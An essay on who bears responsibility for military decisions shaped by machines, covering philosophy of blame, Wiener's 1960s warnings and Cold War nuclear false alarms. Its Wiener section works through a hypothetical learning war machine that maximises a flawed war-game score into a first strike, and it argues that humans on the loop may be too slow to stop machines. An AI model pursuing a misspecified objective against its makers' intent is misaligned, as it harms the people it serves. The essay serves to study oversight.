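# Human responsibility for automated and autonomous military decisions, from the Cold War to 2026

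## What it means to be responsible for a decision a machine has shaped

Armed forces have handed parts of their decisions to machines since the early Cold War. Radars and computers warn of nuclear attack, air-defence systems classify aircraft and guide missiles, and newer software suggests targets to staff officers or steers drones to them. Some of these machines have contributed to the killing of the wrong people, and some have given false warnings of attack. Responsibility can be hard to assign afterwards, because the officer who fired may have relied on a computer, the programmers finished their work years earlier, and the ministry that bought the system never saw the target. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and diplomats have disagreed for decades about who should be blamed or punished in such cases, and who should compensate the victims.

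### Senses of the word

People who argue about responsibility often mean different things by it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI, distinguishes three meanings using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing several colleagues, she is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that killed them, but hardly anyone would blame her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means that it is appropriate to blame or punish her. Her role responsibility consists of the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks and making sure that the room is sealed.

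Causal, role and moral responsibility are connected. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a person can be morally responsible for an outcome only if they played some causal part in it, but that part can be as loose as giving the order. Someone who neglects their role becomes a candidate for blame. A machine can be a cause, but the chapter argues that present machines cannot be morally responsible, because blame is pointless when its target cannot feel it or be changed by it.

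Institutions can also hold people accountable or liable. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, and a person can have it without having done anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay compensation, with or without moral blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wanted to keep the two apart because people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they have found someone to pay, and everyone else goes free. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone who contributed to the result.

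### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually require two things before they call blame fair, and one is control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out a standard account, on which a person controls an act if she could have done something else. A soldier has no such control if someone forces his hand onto a button.

Philosophers disagree about whether people must control the later effects of a decision to be responsible for them. Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows that he may have a seizure, drives anyway, loses control of the car and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds him responsible because he weighed a known risk and took it. It applies the same reasoning to a commander who sends out a weapon that she cannot steer. Other philosophers require control over the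 later events too, and they conclude that some machines create a "responsibility gap", a wrong for which blame seems due but no one meets the conditions for it. The epilepsy example is persuasive, but it depends heavily on what the driver knew about his illness, and the chapter concedes that a gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

That makes the other condition, knowledge, carry a lot of weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with a man called John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of four things:

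- what he is doing, under the right description (he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it, and he does not take the button for a light switch);
- what makes the act wrong;
- what may follow from it;
- that he could do something else instead.

Philosophers disagree about what John must have foreseen to be responsible. Some think he must have foreseen an event of exactly the kind that happened, a broken arm, while others require only that he foresaw harm to somebody. Many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. The choice of standard matters greatly for military software, because its designers can be nearly certain that it will misclassify something but have almost no idea what, where or when.

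Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign, then his ignorance is his own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith called an earlier failure of this kind a "benighting act". The question then is whether John is to blame for that earlier act. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that he is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware, as he did it, that he was doing wrong. If he was not, then that ignorance must also have a culpable origin, and so on. If this argument is right, a very large share of wrongdoers are excused. It assumes that people must consciously have the relevant facts in mind to be blamed, and critics answer that anyone could then avoid blame by declining to think. For an officer at a radar screen this reply seems right, because her training is meant to ensure that she has certain doubts without being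 reminded.

### Where the machine stands, and where the person stands

A machine can enter a military decision at three points. It can sense and warn, as when a satellite and its ground computers report a missile launch. It can recommend, by ranking targets or advising an officer to fire. It can also carry out the attack. A decision-support system is software that warns, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. An automated system carries out a fixed procedure without further human action, like a missile that flies to coordinates an operator typed in. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without an operator intervening.

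Public debate has focused on machines that carry out attacks. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) treats recommendation as a serious problem in its own right and calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI-driven systems until international rules exist.

Military writers describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only stop it. Crews of rocket-defence systems such as Israel's Iron Dome work roughly this way, supervising interceptions and stepping in if necessary. A human out of the loop neither approves attacks nor stops them. If a distracted operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead when the operator is on the loop, but not when they are in it.

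These labels describe a formal arrangement and do not show whether the person understands anything. In setting out what "meaningful human control" should require, Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates that she should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. She needs to know what the attack is for, which objects the weapon will treat as targets (including unintended ones), what its warhead does, and who else is in the area. She also needs time to judge and, if the weapon operates for long, a way to stop it. All of this is harder when the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change.

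A person can approve an attack without knowing who will be killed. In one example, a soldier far from the war zone gives a drone a description of a terror suspect. The drone searches by itself and reports a match, and the soldier reviews the result and orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has identified the wrong man, and the strike kills him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes that the soldier is still responsible, though most people would hold him less responsible than if he had used a pistol, and it links the reduction to his smaller causal role. The knowledge condition explains the reduction better, because his order was as necessary to the death as pulling a trigger would have been, but he had false information and no independent way to check it.

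People who work with complicated software often don't fully understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, judges in several American states have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how they were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Habit can also lead people to ignore a machine's warnings. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, had seen so many harmless error messages that she tended to ignore them, and she missed the sign of an overdose. The opposite habit, automation bias, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, despite other available evidence. In both cases, a person has the authority to decide but uses it poorly, partly because of how other people designed the work.

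### Many hands

Those other people raise a difficulty that is older than military AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. One usual response is to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy. Another is to blame the organisation collectively, or everyone in it. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, because the person at the top may have had little to do with the matter, and blaming everyone ignores what each person did.

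Thompson preferred to keep looking for individuals to hold responsible. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), a reprinted version of the argument, tests whether a person helped to cause the outcome and did so without ignorance or compulsion. Officials can meet these conditions to different degrees, so one can be more responsible than another.

Judging responsibility is largely a matter of deciding which excuses to accept, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) examines the familiar ones. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation because people are replaceable. But if it excuses one official, it also excuses every replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other acts that were sufficient to bring about the result. "I didn't know" fails when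 the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular blunder is still responsible if he should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. "I had no choice" usually means that the official disliked the options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, still makes a choice, and a fair judge considers what alternatives he really had.

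*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats many hands as a problem of finding out how much responsibility each person bears. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the designers had built faults into the ship. On this view a responsibility gap is a different problem, because nobody is responsible and no inquiry could help. Thompson, however, argues that even after an inquiry has assigned every individual fault, the harm can exceed the sum of them. His remedy is to make named people answerable for the design of the organisation, so that next time somebody will have had the job of noticing the flaw.

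### A radar track and 40 seconds

In a hypothetical example, a missile battery guards a city during a border war. Its software labels a radar track "cruise missile" and advises firing. The duty officer, who must approve every launch, approves this one within 40 seconds, during which the aircraft flies about eight kilometres. The aircraft is an airliner with 170 people aboard. The battery's commander set the 40-second limit, a programmer trained the software mostly on recordings of missiles and fighter aircraft, and a procurement official accepted the software after trials over an empty range.

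| | Causal part | Duties of the role | Accountable to | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Approved the launch | Check the label against other evidence, as far as time allows | Commander, board of inquiry | Disciplinary or criminal, depending largely on what she knew |
| Commander | Set the time limit and trained the crew | Give officers the means to check | Higher command, minister | Disciplinary; criminal if he failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime |
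| Programmer | Built the software that produced the label | Test it on the traffic it will meet and record its limits | Employer | Slight in person; a civil claim would more likely name the company |
| Procurement official | Accepted the system for service | Demand realistic trials and pass on their results | Ministry, auditors | Mainly disciplinary, unless she hid or falsified results |
| State | Bought, deployed and used the system | Protect civilians and investigate the shooting | Other states, courts, its own public | Compensation, if it broke a legal obligation |

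Moral responsibility depends on details that this outline leaves open. Suppose the officer's screen also showed a steady climb and a civil identification code, and she did not look. Her ignorance was negligent, and she is to blame. Suppose instead that the screen showed only the label and a countdown. She had control in the limited sense that she could have refused, but she could not tell this label from a correct one, and refusing might have led to deaths in the city. It would be unfair to blame her for shooting down an airliner. It is less clearly unfair to blame her for firing at something she could not identify, particularly if she took the post knowing she would have to do this.

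The worth of the label also depends on the proportion of tracks that are missiles, a figure she probably never saw. Suppose the software flags 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of airliners. If one track in a thousand is a missile and the rest are airliners, 100,000 tracks will produce 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so a warning is right about 9 per cent of the time. If one track in ten is a missile, a warning is right about 92 per cent of the time. The programmer can measure the error rates, and the commander's intelligence staff can estimate how many missiles to expect. Unless somebody has the job of combining the two, nobody in the chain knows how far to trust the machine, and each person can truthfully plead ignorance.

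Thompson's criteria weaken most of those excuses. The commander did not foresee this flight, but a competent commander near a civil air route should expect this kind of mistake. He may reply that a real missile would have left him no more than 40 seconds, but he still had options, such as asking for a line to civil air traffic control. He seems the most to blame, more so than the officer in the version with the bare screen. The programmer is harder to blame for the 170 deaths than for delivering software that had processed very few examples of airliners. How serious that failure was depends on whether anyone told him where the battery would be deployed. The procurement official cannot escape blame by pointing out that a colleague would have signed the same papers.

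A theory that bases responsibility on what someone was aware of is hard to apply to a state. Thompson thinks it matters little whether an organisation is a moral agent, because courts can fine it and the public can condemn it either way. The state can also pay the families, which none of the four individuals could do adequately. But neither a payment nor a minister's announcement that he takes full responsibility identifies the person who should have demanded a better trial. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that leaders who make such announcements typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends there.

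## 1947 to 1964: the first warnings about handing military decisions to machines

Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the first people to ask who answers for a military decision once a machine has a part in it. He had helped to develop such machines himself. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire, in which the gunner has to aim at the place where a bomber will be when the shell arrives. After the war he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and until his death in 1964 he warned the public about its military uses. His warnings contain four separate claims:

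- A machine pursues the goal that people gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind.
- A machine that learns can surprise the people who made it.
- People are so slow compared with machines that they may notice a mistake only when it is too late to correct it.
- People will use machines to escape blame for terrible decisions.

### The refusal of 1947

After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a wartime paper that would help in designing guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) quotes his reasons. He thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information can be a grave act, and that the scientists who built the bomb had ended up responsible for giving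 unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also believed that, in the world of 1947, spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use the weapon.

The letter concerns a person at the start of the chain, years and miles away from any bombing. Wiener held such a person responsible because the use of their work was foreseeable. The company could presumably have found another mathematician, but Thompson's objection to that excuse applies here too.

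Wiener's refusal probably did little to slow the work. He turned down all grants from the Department of Defense, but Technology and Society recounts that American cybernetics was centered in the 1950s in two military-funded laboratories, one of them at MIT. In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener also described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity, so that people outside the laboratories would know what was coming.

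### A checkers program and an air-defence network

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned readers of *Science* about machines that learn. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel completed the first version on the company's 701 computer. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president predicted that the demonstration would raise the share price by 15 points, and it did.

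A game of checkers offers about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, far too many to search, so Samuel had the program look some moves ahead, as a person does, and judge the positions it might reach. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, describes two routines by which the program learned. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how it judged positions.

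Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) explains how a game-playing program can change the way it evaluates moves. The program scores each possible move by weighting and combining several features, such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. After a series of games, it adjusts the weights to raise the score of the kinds of position that occurred mostly in games it won. Wiener's sample weights for these three features are 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. Suppose that one move gains two units of command, and another gains one unit of command, one of mobility and two pieces. Under the first set of weights, the moves score 20 and 17, so the program plays the first. Under the second set, they score 18 and 21, so it plays the other. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose this move and may not have expected it.

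After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel, who was not an expert player. Wiener reported that Samuel learned to win again with some instruction and practice, but Burck wrote in the same year that the machine still beat him consistently. The program was clumsy at finishing off an opponent. It was weak evidence about war, but it showed that a machine could outplay its maker at the task he had set it.

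Armed forces relied on machines that did not learn. The largest was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the United States Air Force began bringing into service in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large IBM computers. The computers combined the readings into tracks, displayed them on screens, and calculated the courses on which fighters or missiles could intercept an intruder. They could also send steering instructions to a fighter's autopilot. Operators selected tracks with light guns and used stored flight plans to identify unknown aircraft. Officers still decided whether a track was hostile and which weapons to send, but they saw only the picture of the sky that the computers had assembled. SAGE was therefore a decision-support system in its warning role and a partly automated system once an interception had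 begun.

In his 1960 article, Wiener wrote that non-learning machines were probably already in use for push-button war, though he did not name SAGE. He expected learning machines to follow.

### A war machine trained on games

Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a talisman for £200, and a man from the factory where his son works offers him that sum because the machinery has killed the boy. Wiener wrote that this sort of magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A business owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may likewise go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy.

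In Wiener's military example, somebody uses a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear missiles. A machine like Samuel's learns from a record of past games, so this one would need a record of nuclear wars. No such record exists, and Wiener remarked that humanity would probably be wiped out before it had enough experience to program the machine properly. The weapons would also have changed by then. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, which is how staff officers learn much of their strategy. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and the machine would adjust its policy to win under that rule. If the rule omitted something the country cared about, the machine would sacrifice it whenever doing so improved the score. It could then settle on a policy that wins under the rule but would destroy the nation, even if the machine worked as designed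 and nobody wanted that result.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that a war game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and deducts one for each base lost. If a country waits, nothing happens and the score is zero. If it strikes first, it destroys 80 enemy bases but loses 30 of its own bases and 40 of its cities.

| Scoring rule | Score for waiting | Score for striking first | Policy the machine prefers |
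|---|---|---|---|
| Cities do not count | 0 | 50 | Strike first |
| Each lost city costs 1 point | 0 | 10 | Strike first |
| Each lost city costs 2 points | 0 | −30 | Wait |

Wiener proposed writing survival explicitly into the definition of victory. The middle row shows that including survival is not enough, because somebody must also decide how many bases a city is worth. In this game, the machine's choice changes at 1.25 points per city. Whoever picks that number has made much of the decision about war, possibly years earlier and when it seemed to be a technical setting.

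Wiener had a reasonable answer to the objection that no general staff would forget national survival. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so people could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow. Low estimates suited the missile companies, as well as the generals and admirals, who would have little purpose if war had become pure self-destruction. This argument is more convincing than his example, because a war game that includes survival can still badly underestimate the threat to it.

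Wiener had much less evidence that anyone was building the machine. In 1964 he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was "toying with the idea", but a lack of contrary evidence is little reason to believe it. He had slightly better evidence that people were interested. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950; revised 1954) notes that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and determines the best move.

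### Surprise and delay

Many people thought Wiener's fears absurd because they believed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. Wiener granted that this was true in one sense, since Samuel had built the capacity to learn into his program. But Samuel had not foreseen all the habits it would acquire. Wiener argued that if he had, Samuel would have beaten the program easily. That doesn't follow, because someone who knew every weight in the program might still lose to its faster calculation and fewer mistakes. Still, a designer can understand a learning procedure completely and be unable to say what the machine will do after it has learned.

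Designers have some choice about where surprises can occur. In the revised edition of his earlier book, Wiener distinguished a preference, which allows other behaviour, from a constraint, which the designer fixes and learning cannot alter. If the rules of chess are not built into a chess machine as constraints, it may start doing something else entirely without notice. Designers can be asked to defend their choice of what to fix. If a team builds a war machine and leaves "never launch without an order" as a preference, it can hardly excuse an unordered launch by saying that learning is unpredictable, because it chose not to make the rule a constraint.

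A machine's surprises matter most when people have no time to deal with them. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but they might take much longer to understand it than the machine takes to act, perhaps years or generations longer. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. He gave the example of a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

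An off switch does not solve this problem. Wiener explained why using the example of locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. Similarly, an operator can turn the machine off but does not know when she should, because it acts faster than she can get the information she needs. This objection applies to any arrangement that puts a human on the loop. The nuclear false alarms of the following decades would put officers in this position, with minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's warning.

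Wiener also had doubts about "fail-safe" devices, which engineers design to fail harmlessly, like a pump that empties itself when it might otherwise explode. He thought they were legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understood, but of very little value against any other.

David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler soon took up the warning about time, worrying in *Science* that military computers would react too fast for the people who nominally made the judgements. Burck complained that they were speculating and assuming that people would take the worst possible course, and he pointed out that military experts were already studying the problem. He was right that Johnson and Kobler had no experience to go on, but studying the shortage of time did not remove it, especially since the enemy's missiles determined how much time there was.

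### The wish to be blameless

In 1964 Wiener described the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or organiser who is impatient with human beings because they are undependable and admires machines for their speed and accuracy. Wiener suspected a further motive, the desire to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors whose policies one may not question, or on a device that nobody fully understands but everybody takes to be objective. He saw this motive in shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, in Adolf Eichmann's plea that he had followed orders when he organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and in the practice of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

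These cases are less alike than Wiener suggested. Sailors who draw lots may simply be sharing a terrible risk fairly, and they could defend the method openly. The firing squad is a closer parallel to a machine that recommends an attack. The blanks let each man believe that he may not have fired a fatal shot, but all of them agreed to take aim. The machine can similarly make it less clear who or what caused a death, but somebody still agreed to act on its recommendation. Wiener admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any concrete case, and he offered no evidence of how common it is.

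This claim seems to conflict with the two about surprise and delay. If an officer could neither foresee what the machine would do nor stop it in time, she lacked both knowledge and control, and her plea of innocence may be honest. Wiener answered by pointing to the earlier decision to rely on the machine. He wrote that a man who understands what he is doing will not transfer the choice between good and evil to a machine "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice". He also argued that we should not let a machine decide our conduct unless we have first examined the laws of its action. The same reasoning applied to the epileptic driver. It is a good argument for holding a government responsible if it installs a launching machine after hearing Wiener's warnings, but a much weaker one for blaming a lieutenant who is posted to the machine ten years later.

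Wiener thought that removing the computer would not be enough to restore responsibility, because an army, bureau or corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is also a machine. His concern is close to the problem of many hands, which Thompson described three decades later, but Wiener was more interested in what such an organisation does to its members than in how to divide the blame among them.

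### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces a passage in which he denied that a machine is a genie, works by magic or has a will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer specified. Apart from infrequent malfunctions, he said, a machine puts out only what has been put into it. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

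This fails as an answer to the claim about goals. Wiener's war machine has no will and needs none, because it does exactly what its scoring rule requires. Samuel used "intention" for whatever the programmer specified, but the problem is that people can specify something other than what they want. In the war game above, striking first is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense because it follows from the rule, but the person who wrote the rule might be horrified by it.

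Samuel had a stronger case on surprise. He was right that his program never departed from its instructions. He explained to Burck that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. But this explanation also supports Wiener's claim about delay, because an officer who must judge a machine's advice in a few minutes cannot carry out years of analysis first. Samuel did not answer that claim in the passage from *Science*, and his exception for infrequent malfunctions is not very reassuring when one failure could start a nuclear war.

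Samuel's reply does succeed against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters, arguing that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and he suggested that machines were coming closer to ruling mankind. But a slave resists because he has purposes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program, or a larger machine of the same kind, would acquire any. The four claims, however, do not depend on this comparison.

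Many scientists found Wiener's politics tiresome. In his introduction to a later printing of Wiener's book, Steve Heims recalls that outside mathematics, most of Wiener's colleagues thought him an eccentric at best. The public was more receptive. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) notes that *God and Golem, Inc.* was popular and widely reviewed, in a decade when films such as *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* dealt with similar fears.

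Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he sent comments to P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified, because computers had done so much good. Samuel's evidence came from factories and information handling. He did not discuss weapons, although nine months earlier a faulty computer component had sent American commanders false warnings of a Soviet missile attack.

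Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But the two men were closer on blame than either seems to have noticed. Wiener had written that the danger to society comes from what people make of the machine. If Samuel was right that every intention in a machine is a human one, the official at the button cannot blame the computer, which is what Wiener wanted to establish. Samuel's principle does not identify which human is responsible, however. He spoke of the programmer, but the programmer of a war machine might have taken the scoring rule from a staff officer's war game. That game might have relied on an estimate of civilian deaths that a ministry had asked somebody to keep low.

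## 1958 to 1985: automated warning of nuclear attack and the people who judged it

Wiener feared a learning machine that would decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly built more modest systems, in which radars, satellites and computers warned of an attack and people decided whether to launch. These systems gave many false warnings, and officers had only minutes to recognise them.

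They had so little time because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. A missile in a silo is a fixed target, so a government that waits for proof may lose the weapons it would retaliate with. Supporters also expected the practice to deter the Soviet Union, which would gain little by bombing empty silos. But if the warning turns out to be false, nobody can recall a missile as they could a bomber.

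### From the satellite to the launch crew

Bruce Blair, a launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s, became a persistent critic of launch on warning. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a timetable for how the United States would respond to a missile launched from Russia. It describes recent procedures, but the steps resemble those in place by 1980.

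| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
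| 10–17 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight while the president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the codes in the message, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

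The radar evidence arrives during the roughly seven minutes the president has to deliberate. Blair notes that any other senior advisers who manage to join the call in time only listen unless the president asks for their views.

A missile from a submarine near the coast allows far less time. Satellites would detect it shortly after launch and coastal radars within minutes. A 1981 Pentagon study examined a case in which the attack on American command and communications systems came 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents, the study found no combination of equipment and procedures that would leave enough time to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

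American officials disagreed about launch on warning for two decades. In the early 1960s the first radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office. Satellites later increased the notice to 25 to 30 minutes. On 1 October 1979 the American war plan gained a "launch under attack" option, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined in the same way as launch on warning. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, wanted the option cancelled because he thought the sensors were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. Pentagon analysts had objected a year earlier that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate but should not have to.

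Formal responsibility lay with the president. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, notes that no American officer could start using nuclear weapons unless the president or his successor authorised it. But it observes that the president would have to make a decision of unprecedented weight in a few minutes, using information from remote sensors. A computer scientist later asked a court whether such a decision was really the president's. The president's knowledge depended on officers further down the chain, who several times had to decide whether a computer was wrong.

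### Moonrise over Greenland

In 1958 the United States began building a large radar station at Thule in Greenland to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. The radars transmitted two fans of radio waves, one above the other, and computers used the echoes to estimate where a rising object had come from and where it would land. The station started initial operations on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the display at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) in Colorado showed alarm level five, the highest level.

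The radars had detected the moon rising. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers produced no impact predictions afterward. Ray names no officer. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, who asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. This account is plausible but has a weaker source, and both the lack of impact predictions and Khrushchev's location could have influenced the decision. Slemon suffered no evident harm to his career and kept his post until 1964.

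Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. However that figure was calculated, it did not account for the moon, which the designers had forgotten. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. It had also planned to give Thule tracking radars to reduce false alarms, but because of a spending limit the station opened without any. A tracking radar might have exposed the mistake sooner. The officers in Colorado therefore had to make up for decisions that engineers and budget officials had made years before.

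Engineers soon stopped echoes from the moon from reaching the computer. Passing vehicles, test equipment and then satellites caused more false alarms, and each time the engineers fixed the cause afterwards.

### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The sensors had detected nothing. A simulated attack from a test had entered the live warning display, which automatically sent it on to other command centres.

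*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Harold Brown, by then Secretary of Defense, had written for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and detected no attack. A conference of officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. Meanwhile, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

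Brown praised the people involved "at every level" for acting responsibly. The press, relying on Pentagon briefings, blamed a NORAD staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. Software that was testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

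In a famous anecdote, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dated this to November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but the political scientist Scott Sagan puts that alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado. The call may have come on 3 June 1980, when another alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The number 2,200 fits the June alarm well, because that fault turned zeros into twos.

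NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the alarm for the Senate. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine missiles and then, 18 seconds later, more. The command's duty controller telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing, but he still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false. They had three reasons:

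- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The duty controller was following his instructions, which at the time were to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater called his order prudent, since bombers need every available minute to escape. NORAD then ran the same equipment to find the fault. This produced another false alarm on 6 June, and some crews again started their engines. Strategic Air Command changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's warning with data direct from the sensors before alerting the crews.

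### How often an alarm is real

These alarms were the serious ones among thousands of lesser events, according to figures from Hart and Goldwater. When data were ambiguous, officers at the command posts held a conference, which they could raise to a higher level if the threat persisted.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
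| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The other two threat assessment conferences concerned an old rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979 and a Soviet training exercise in March 1980. The exercise used real missiles, and one launch produced an unusual estimate of where they might land. Separately, computer and communications faults sent false data. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

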